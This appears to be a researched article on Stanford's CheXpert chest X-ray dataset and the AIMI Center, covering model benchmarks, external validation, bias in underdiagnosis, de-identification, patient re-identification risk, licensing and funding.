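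| 3 | Conditional-Training-LSR | 15 October 2019 | 0.929 | 2.6 |
| 11 | desmond | 16 December 2019 | 0.927 | 3.0 |
| 98 | Stanford baseline | 23 January 2019 | 0.907 | 1.8 |

The leaderboard's figure of 1.8 for the baseline doesn't match the results in the 2019 paper, which amount to 11 wins in 15 comparisons, or 2.2 radiologists per condition. The leaderboard figure must either use a stricter definition of a win or come from a different version of the model.

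Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization*, describe the winning entry. The usual cross-entropy loss scores images one at a time, whereas AUC compares them in pairs. An established alternative trains on pairs, with the loss

(1 − h(x) + h(x′))²

where h(x) is the score of a positive image and h(x′) that of a negative one. The loss is zero only when the positive image scores exactly 1 higher. If the gap is already 1.5, the loss is 0.25, and training pulls a correctly ranked pair back together. Wrong labels also do damage, because training tries to force the mislabelled pair apart in the wrong direction.

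Yuan and colleagues replaced this with a penalty on the average gap, max(0, m − a + b)². Here a is the mean score of positive images, b is the mean score of negative images, and m is a margin the developer chooses. The penalty is zero once a exceeds b by at least m. Other terms in the loss keep each group's scores close together. A smaller m limits the harm from wrong labels, which is useful because CheXpert's labels are noisy. The team first trained its networks with cross-entropy, then retrained them with the new loss, and submitted a combination of five networks for each condition.

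The winner scored 0.9305 and the runner-up 0.9299. That difference means very little with only 500 patients, since the 95% confidence interval for the models' AUC on consolidation alone ran from 0.879 to 0.948 in *CheXternal*. The runner-up, from Vietnam's Vingroup, had reached nearly the same score a year earlier by a different method, which *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) describes. Part of the progress probably came from combining networks, since each of the ten leading entries that *CheXpedition* examined combined between 8 and 32 of them.

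The competition is now closed. The last leaderboard entry, dated 2 November 2022, scored 0.887, and no one had beaten the August 2020 record. Stanford ML Group now links to the test labels on GitHub but gives no release date. Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize*, which accompanies a 2022 paper, adds outlines of ten findings on the validation and test images. Researchers can still use the 500 test studies, but CodaLab no longer keeps the labels hidden from them, so readers have to trust that nobody tuned a model to the test set.

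While the test labels were hidden, some researchers tested on the 200 validation studies. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) did so with only eight positive cases of pneumonia. Others set aside part of the training data and tested against its report-derived labels. A "CheXpert AUC" can therefore refer to three different tests, and only scores on the 500 studies can be compared with the leaderboard.

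Newer work has also used the test images for other tasks. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tested how well multimodal language models, which take both images and text, locate the ten findings on the 668 test radiographs. Such results don't update the 2020 record, which is for deciding whether a finding is present.

### Other hospitals, phone photos and film

In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested the ten best CheXpert entries available as of November 2019, without retraining, on 420 radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland. The models' mean AUC was 0.897, compared with 0.924 on the CheXpert test set. With thresholds set to match the radiologists' average specificity, the models found 75.0% of atelectasis cases versus the radiologists' 64.6%, and 61.7% of cardiomegaly cases versus 48.5%. The models found fewer cases than the radiologists only for consolidation, at 44.3% versus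 45.6%.

*CheXternal* used the same 420 radiographs and found that five of the eight models did significantly better than the radiologists on average, and none did worse. This time the models did much better than the radiologists on consolidation, with an MCC of 0.551 against 0.455, so the earlier result evidently depends on the measure or the choice of models.

Comparing the models with radiologists helps show whether a low score reflects a weak model or harder images. On cardiomegaly, the models' MCC fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at the NIH, while the radiologists' fell from 0.566 to 0.492. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that the NIH images may be harder, which may explain part of the drop, although the models' score fell more than the radiologists'. These results show that training on Stanford's patients can produce models that work at another US institution, but they cover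 only one such institution and five conditions.

*CheXpedition* also tested the models on tuberculosis, for which CheXpert has no label. It used each model's consolidation score instead, since consolidation is a common sign of the disease on X-rays. The mean AUC was 0.851 on two public collections, from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in Maryland. This was competitive with some models trained specifically for tuberculosis, though the best such model had reached 0.990.

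Many clinics still use X-ray film, which a doctor could photograph with a phone. To imitate this, a physician photographed the CheXpert test images on a computer monitor, spending at most five seconds on each. The mean AUC of ten models fell only slightly, from 0.924 on the original images to 0.916 on the photos. In *CheXternal*, however, all eight models did significantly worse on the photos, and three did significantly worse than radiologists who had read the original images.

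Models scored lower on photos of real film. Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXphoto?* describes a sister competition that included 250 hidden phone photos of films from Vietnamese hospitals. The best entry, from October 2021, had an AUC of 0.850 on the films and 0.89 on Stanford's images. Two entries from June 2020 scored 0.91 on Stanford's images but only 0.74 and 0.72 on the films. The films differed from the training data in hospital, country and medium, so it is unclear which difference lowered the scores. Still, the gap shows that photos of Stanford's images on a monitor were too easy a substitute for photos of real film.

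### CheXzero learns from reports

In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (2022), Tiu, Talius and colleagues, including Langlotz, trained a model called CheXzero without using the labeler. They used 377,110 radiographs and the accompanying reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, because CheXpert did not yet include its reports. The model learned to match each image to its report. To test for consolidation, the researchers gave it the phrases "consolidation" and "no consolidation" and calculated a probability from how strongly each phrase matched the image.

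On the CheXpert test set, CheXzero reached a mean AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.931 for Yuan and colleagues' model. CheXzero's average MCC was 0.523 and the radiologists' was 0.530, a difference well within the margin of error. Measured by F1 score, CheXzero did significantly better than the radiologists on cardiomegaly and significantly worse on atelectasis.

CheXzero's final score still depended on some labelled images, because it came from combining the ten versions of the model that did best on a labelled validation set. The best single version scored 0.878. Results were also uneven beyond the five competition conditions. On PadChest, a separate collection, CheXzero's AUC was at least 0.9 for 6 of 57 findings but below 0.7 for 19.

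CheXpert's main contribution here was its test set. The result suggests that large collections of reports can replace much of the labelling work, but a reference standard from radiologists is still needed to show that the replacement worked.

### Radiologists who see a model's predictions

A model that matches radiologists on a test may not help them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment with 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases from Stanford's health system. A CheXpert model gave each of 15 conditions a probability from 0 to 100, and radiologists gave their own probabilities with and without seeing the model's. The reference standard was the average estimate of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital.

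Of the 140 participants, 107 came from companies that read images remotely. They each read 60 cases, half with the model's help. The other 33, from a Vietnamese health system, read the same 60 cases in four sessions, at least two weeks apart and under different conditions each time.

Yu and colleagues measured how much the model's help reduced a radiologist's error, in points on the 100-point scale. The average benefit was close to zero. They also used experience, specialty and familiarity with AI to predict which half of the radiologists would benefit more. That half improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Individual effects ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more than their colleagues.

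The accuracy of the model's prediction mattered far more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the prediction was within 20 points of the reference standard, but rose by 16.8 when it was off by more than 80. Such large mistakes were rare (371 readings, against 176,130 in the most accurate group), but radiologists evidently couldn't always recognise them.

Part of this pattern may come from the cases, since an image that misleads a model may also be unusual in other ways. Yu and colleagues warned against inferring a psychological mechanism from the results. The participants saw only the model's probabilities, with no marks on the image. The finding that bad advice misleads experts probably applies to other models, but the near-zero average is specific to this model and this way of presenting its output.

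### Which patients the models miss

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, an NIH collection and all three combined. They calculated the underdiagnosis rate for each group of patients, which is the share of people with a finding whom the model marked as having none. If hospitals used such a model to decide whom to see first, the patients it underdiagnosed would wait longer.

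In the CheXpert models, women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The often-cited results on Black and Hispanic patients and on patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, come from the Boston data, because CheXpert then recorded only age and sex. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates instead, although the estimate for patients over 80 was based on only 37 images labelled "no finding".

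Groups with more wrong all-clears generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective bias, since general inaccuracy would have raised both. They also reported that, among patients the model cleared, women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people, which points the other way.

Both can be true when one group is healthier. For example, if a model tests 100 young patients, 20 of them ill, and clears 5 of the ill and 60 of the healthy, it misses 25% of the ill, but only 8% of those it clears are ill. If it tests 100 old patients, 80 of them ill, and clears 8 of the ill and 10 of the healthy, it misses only 10% of the ill, but 44% of those it clears are ill. An ill young patient has good reason to care about the share of ill patients missed, while a doctor deciding whether to trust an all-clear needs to know the share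 of cleared patients who are ill.

The results are also hard to interpret because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested against labels extracted from reports, and they noted that radiologists or the labeler might already be less accurate for some groups. Their CheXpert models had an average AUC of 0.805 over 14 labels, which is not comparable with the leaderboard's scores on five. The study is good evidence that a respectable average can hide large differences between groups, but it can't show whether the images, the reports or the training caused them.

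Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can recognise a patient's race from medical images. A disease model could therefore use race in its predictions even if race isn't one of its inputs. This finding doesn't show that any particular disease model does so. A gap in error rates between racial groups wouldn't be enough to show it either, because the groups in a test set may also differ in age and in the proportion of people who are ill.

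Ben Glocker and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2023 study of foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. According to RSNA's *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset sample*, they used the same CheXpert patients and data splits as Gichoya and colleagues, drew 1,000 patients from each of three racial groups for some analyses, and resampled the test set to balance the groups. If a gap between groups shrinks after balancing, the mix of patients explains at least part of it, while if the gap remains, the model or the labels are more likely causes. The study responds to how researchers measure bias and doesn't settle whether a particular model is biased.

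Newer models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, from March 2025, reports a difference of around 20% in underdiagnosis rates between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. That figure comes from the Boston data, so it is evidence about models in general rather than about CheXpert.

### From one hospital to 79 sites

Every patient in CheXpert went to Stanford, a weakness one would expect from Langlotz's own study of geography. Stanford released CheXpert alongside MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, partly so that researchers could train at one hospital and test at the other. But the same labeler produced the labels for both, so a model that learns the labeler's mistakes from the Stanford data will be marked correct for repeating them on the Boston data. Tests on images that radiologists have labeled avoid this problem,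 but they have so far been small.

ReXGradient-160K, announced in 2025, covers many more sites than CheXpert. It comes from the company Gradient Health and the lab of Pranav Rajpurkar, a joint first author of the CheXpert paper. DOTmed's *The Rajpurkar Lab and Gradient Health unveil ReXGradient-160K* gives its size as 160,000 studies of more than 109,000 patients, from 79 sites in three US health systems. CheXpert has more studies, about 188,000, but they come from only 65,240 patients. That is almost three studies per patient, compared with about one and a half in ReXGradient-160K, so the newer collection is the better choice for a developer who wants variety.

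Xiaoman Zhang, a researcher in Rajpurkar's lab, said that it would let developers test whether tools "perform reliably across the board". It can do that for the United States, although the 79 sites belong to just three health systems and may share equipment and habits. None of them can represent the Vietnamese hospitals on whose films the CheXphoto entries performed so poorly.

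## How AIMI de-identifies, licenses and releases its datasets

When Stanford released CheXpert in 2019, it held back the radiologists' reports and gave only each patient's age and sex. In 2024 Stanford released CheXpert Plus, which contains 187,711 reports on 64,725 patients. Chambon and colleagues also list eight facts about each patient: age, sex, race, ethnicity, type of insurance, body mass index, whether the patient has died, and whether the patient needs an interpreter.

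The insurance field gives the patient's status in February 2024, more than six years after the last X-ray in the collection. Someone who had private insurance at the time of the X-ray may therefore be listed under a public programme.

### Four steps for 187,711 reports

Chambon and colleagues counted 853,878 identifying "spans" in the reports, a span being a stretch of text such as a name or a date. That is between four and five per report. Dates account for 538,160 of them, record numbers and other unique identifiers for 233,244, and the names of healthcare workers for 57,274. Removing them took a year and 25 to 30 annotators, or roughly 6,300 to 7,500 reports each. The work had four steps:

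1. A language model marked every word that belonged to a name, date or other identifier, and software replaced each identifier with a realistic false one.
2. Annotators read each report with the false details highlighted and marked any real ones that the model had missed.
3. The software replaced those as well.
4. A board-certified radiologist checked a list that paired each real detail with its false replacement.

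The false details are meant to protect patients when the software misses a real one. If the software blacked out the names it found, any name left would obviously be real. When it replaces them with invented names instead, a reader who sees "Dr Moreno" can't tell whether that doctor exists. Researchers can still follow a disease over time because a separate field gives the order of each patient's studies.

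According to Chambon and colleagues, the model missed 23 spans entirely and 841 in part, for instance by catching only one end of a span. The June 2024 version of their paper gives the 841 as 0.01% of the total, but it is 0.1%. The categories in the paper's table add up to 864,085, 10,207 more than the stated total. The table lists 10,324 for both phone numbers and patient names, and changing either figure to 117 makes the sum match the total. One of them is probably a copying error, so the reports may have contained about ten thousand patient names or only about a hundred.

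An error rate of one span in a thousand is very good, but it includes only the misses that annotators noticed. If they noticed 95% of them, the 864 known misses would imply a total of about 909, and some 45 real details would remain in the published reports. The radiologist's check would not have found these, because it covered only details that the model or an annotator had already marked. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes using a language model to recover identifying details that both the de-identification software and the reference answers for grading it had missed.

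The error rate also matters outside Stanford because the software is open source. Langlotz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that other laboratories had used it more than 10 million times. If a laboratory runs it without a year of human review, any identifiers the software misses stay in the data. The software may also miss more of them in reports written in another hospital's style.

CheXpert Plus supplies its images as DICOM files, the standard hospital format. Each file combines a picture with a header of technical and personal details. Software removed the personal details from the headers, people checked the results, and Stanford released up to 47 header fields, such as the manufacturer and the exposure time. The team relied on the 2019 release for the pictures themselves, since Stanford had already hidden any identifying text in them.

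### Matching an X-ray to a person

None of these steps changes the patient's anatomy. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of whether anatomy alone can identify a patient, in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*. They trained a neural network on pairs of chest X-rays from the NIH collection, half of them showing the same patient twice. The network reduces each image to 128 numbers, compares the two sets, and outputs a score for how likely the images are to show the same person. After training on 800,000 pairs, it reached an AUC of 0.994 on patients it had not seen.

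The team then ran the network on CheXpert without retraining it. Its AUC was 0.987 on 16,486 pairs of X-rays. It recognised 92.5% of the pairs from the same patient and wrongly matched 3.7% of the pairs from different patients.

At a false-match rate of 3.7%, comparing one X-ray with 200,000 others would produce about 7,400 false matches. An attacker could avoid checking them all by ranking the images by similarity and looking only at the top of the list. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a second network to do this and tested it on 6,454 CheXpert images. The closest match showed the same patient 94% of the time. The full collection is more than 30 times larger and so contains more look-alikes, which could lower that accuracy, though the network was right over 99% of the time on 25,596 NIH images.

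Hospitals probably could not prevent this by cropping or blacking out parts of the image. The first network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, and worked about as well on patients with no visible clips or other foreign material. A version of that network still recognised 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart. Shrinking the images helps only a little. At 224 pixels a side, the closest match in the NIH collection was still correct almost 98% of the time. Another group later used CheXpert to test its own method of identifying people, in *Channel and Spatial Attention in Chest X-Ray Radiographs*.

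To put a name to a match, an attacker would need an X-ray of a known person, which Packhäuser and colleagues suggest could come from a stolen CD or a breach at a hospital or insurer. That requirement makes an attack on a random patient unlikely, but CheXpert Plus has increased what a successful one would reveal. In 2019 a match would have revealed a set of labels, an age and a sex. Now it would also reveal the patient's race, insurance and other demographic fields, along with all of their reports in the collection, because the files group studies by patient. The demographic fields would also help an attacker rule out a look-alike, which matters because the ranking produces a closest image even for people who were never Stanford patients.

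One defence is to alter the images before release. *LAPIS* (2026) isolates the part of an image's encoding that carries the patient's identity and trains a program to redraw the image with that part replaced. On the NIH collection, this cut the AUC of the strongest matching attack from 0.961 to 0.791 and lowered the average AUC for detecting disease by only 0.012. The attack still did far better than guessing, which would score 0.5. A radiologist might also object to redrawn anatomy, and Stanford took the opposite approach with CheXpert Plus, releasing better images than before.

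Another defence is to keep the data in one place. *The Scottish Medical Imaging Archive* describes a collection of 57.3 million radiology studies from the whole Scottish population, linked to medical records. Researchers work on extracts inside a secure national environment and pay enough to cover the cost. The custodians of an archive like this can see who uses the data and withdraw access. AIMI lets researchers download its files, which is much more convenient for them, but Stanford can't see how they use the files on their own computers.

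Stanford therefore depends on two safeguards, checks before release and promises afterwards. Langlotz and colleagues say that after software de-identifies the data, a person reviews every data point AIMI releases. This review can catch a name on a necklace or a date in a report. Without enough review, personal information can remain in the data. Packhäuser and colleagues recall that in 2017 Google called off the release of 100,000 NIH chest X-rays two days before publication, after the NIH warned that they still contained personal information. Human review can't prevent a patient from being identified by their rib cage, because a reviewer couldn't sensibly remove anything from the image to hide it.

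To address that risk, the 2020 ethical framework relies on recipients promising not to re-identify anyone. This ban should deter university researchers, who could lose their reputations and jobs, but it will do little to stop someone who signs in bad faith and compares images in private. It also creates a problem for honest researchers, who can measure the risk only by attempting the matching. Packhäuser and colleagues matched images to one another without trying to name anyone, and they point out that the method is useful for checking whether the same patients appear in two datasets that are supposed to be separate.

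### Heart videos, lung clots and thyroid clips

CheXpert is AIMI's best-known dataset but not typical of the rest. EchoNet-Dynamic, for instance, consists of 10,030 ultrasound videos of the heart. Experts traced the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and recorded the ejection fraction, which is the share of the chamber's blood that leaves with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume after contraction) / volume when full

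If the chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and 54 after contracting, the ejection fraction is 55%. The labels in EchoNet-Dynamic are therefore measured from the images, which avoids the main weakness of CheXpert's labels, that software inferred them from reports.

Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, call AIMI's heart collections "the de facto standard" among open datasets in their field. They report that the original EchoNet-Dynamic model estimated ejection fraction with an average error of 4.1 percentage points. On outside data the error rose to 6.0 points, although the AUC for detecting heart failure fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The larger error would matter more to a hospital tracking a patient's ejection fraction from visit to visit than to one that wanted only a warning of heart failure.

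Alongside their praise, Kumar and Blaivas criticise open ultrasound datasets in general, including AIMI's. They complain that most come from one centre and one manufacturer's machines, use still frames instead of video, and include little information about the equipment or the patients. The criticism about still frames doesn't apply to EchoNet-Dynamic or AIMI's collection of thyroid clips, which both contain video. The criticism about single centres is harder to answer, and critics also make it of CheXpert. Kumar and Blaivas would like data from many centres and types of machine, including handheld ones, several expert annotators per image with their disagreements recorded, and a way for users to report labelling errors.

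INSPECT is a dataset on pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and combines imaging with patients' medical records. Stanford HAI presents INSPECT, EHRSHOT and MedAlign as three de-identified sets of long-term records for testing healthcare AI, all free for noncommercial research. EHRSHOT tests how well a model learns a new task from a few examples. Long-term records show what happened to patients later, which a single X-ray can't. They also contain more facts that an acquaintance might recognise, so removing names protects patients less than it would in a set of heart videos.

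The number of datasets in AIMI's catalogue has grown steadily, but the total number of images is hard to establish because the published counts conflict. In August 2021, Stanford HAI reported that AIMI had nine datasets with more than 1 million images, and Lungren expected that number to double within a year. In December 2024, Langlotz and colleagues put the total at over 384,000 images in 20 datasets. Neither the 2021 article nor the 2024 paper explains the discrepancy. In November 2026, AIMI's home page, *The AIMI Center*, gave "over 32" datasets and no number of images.

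The 2024 paper mentions 223,000 chest radiographs. If its total of 384,000 images includes them, one project supplied 58% of all the images AIMI had released.

### Who may use the data, and who pays

AIMI charges nothing for noncommercial research. Under the CheXpert Plus agreement, as Chambon and colleagues summarise it, users may not use the data commercially or "distribute, publish or reproduce a copy of this dataset". The ban on redistribution helps to protect patients, because everyone who holds the data should have accepted Stanford's terms. But a group that finds thousands of wrong labels can't simply post a corrected copy of the dataset, so other users depend on AIMI to issue one.

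Stanford first hosted the collection with Microsoft. According to Stanford HAI's 2021 article, the two planned a platform that would hold data from institutions around the world and offer computing power to researchers without their own. In 2024 Langlotz and colleagues still named Microsoft, where Lungren by then worked, as the programme's cloud partner. Stanford AIMI now sends researchers to Redivis, an online service for storing and sharing data. According to Stanford Libraries' *Data Farm*, Stanford contracts with Redivis, and a dataset's owner can keep it private, share it with named people or make it public. Researchers can also analyse data on Redivis itself, which AIMI could use to move towards the Scottish arrangement for its most sensitive datasets, but it continues to offer downloads.

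Stanford AIMI's page for CheXpert Plus acknowledges support from two federal funders, the National Institutes of Health (through the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center) and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. Companies can support AIMI through its *Industry Affiliate Program*, which lists annual fees from $25,000 for a start-up to $350,000 for a "strategic" affiliate. The fees buy meetings with researchers, opportunities to recruit students and, at the top level, a seat on an advisory board. The listed benefits do not include a dataset licence. The 2024 paper reported that 16 affiliates supported the programme. In May 2026 the programme's page named two active members, the drug company Bayer and Weill Cornell Medicine's campus in Qatar.

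Langlotz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AIMI was "not yet financially self-sustaining". Commercial licences were one of their planned remedies, and by November 2026 organisations needed one to use the data commercially. The centre also shares unreleased data with companies and universities under separate agreements for joint projects.

Whether the licences comply with the framework's rule against charging more than cost depends on the fees, which AIMI doesn't list on its dataset page, and on what AIMI counts as a cost. A year of de-identification by 25 to 30 people is plainly expensive, but federal grants covered some of the work on CheXpert Plus. If AIMI charged companies for all of it, Stanford would recover money it had never spent. Stanford could reasonably reply that the surplus pays for the next free dataset, but the framework as stated limits what a provider may charge, regardless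 of how it uses the proceeds.

Langlotz also has interests on the other side of such deals. He has holdings in Bunkerhill Health and whiterabbit.ai, and in 2024 he also disclosed a seat on Bunkerhill's board and advisory roles with stock options at GalileoCDS, Sirona Medical, Adra and Kheiron.
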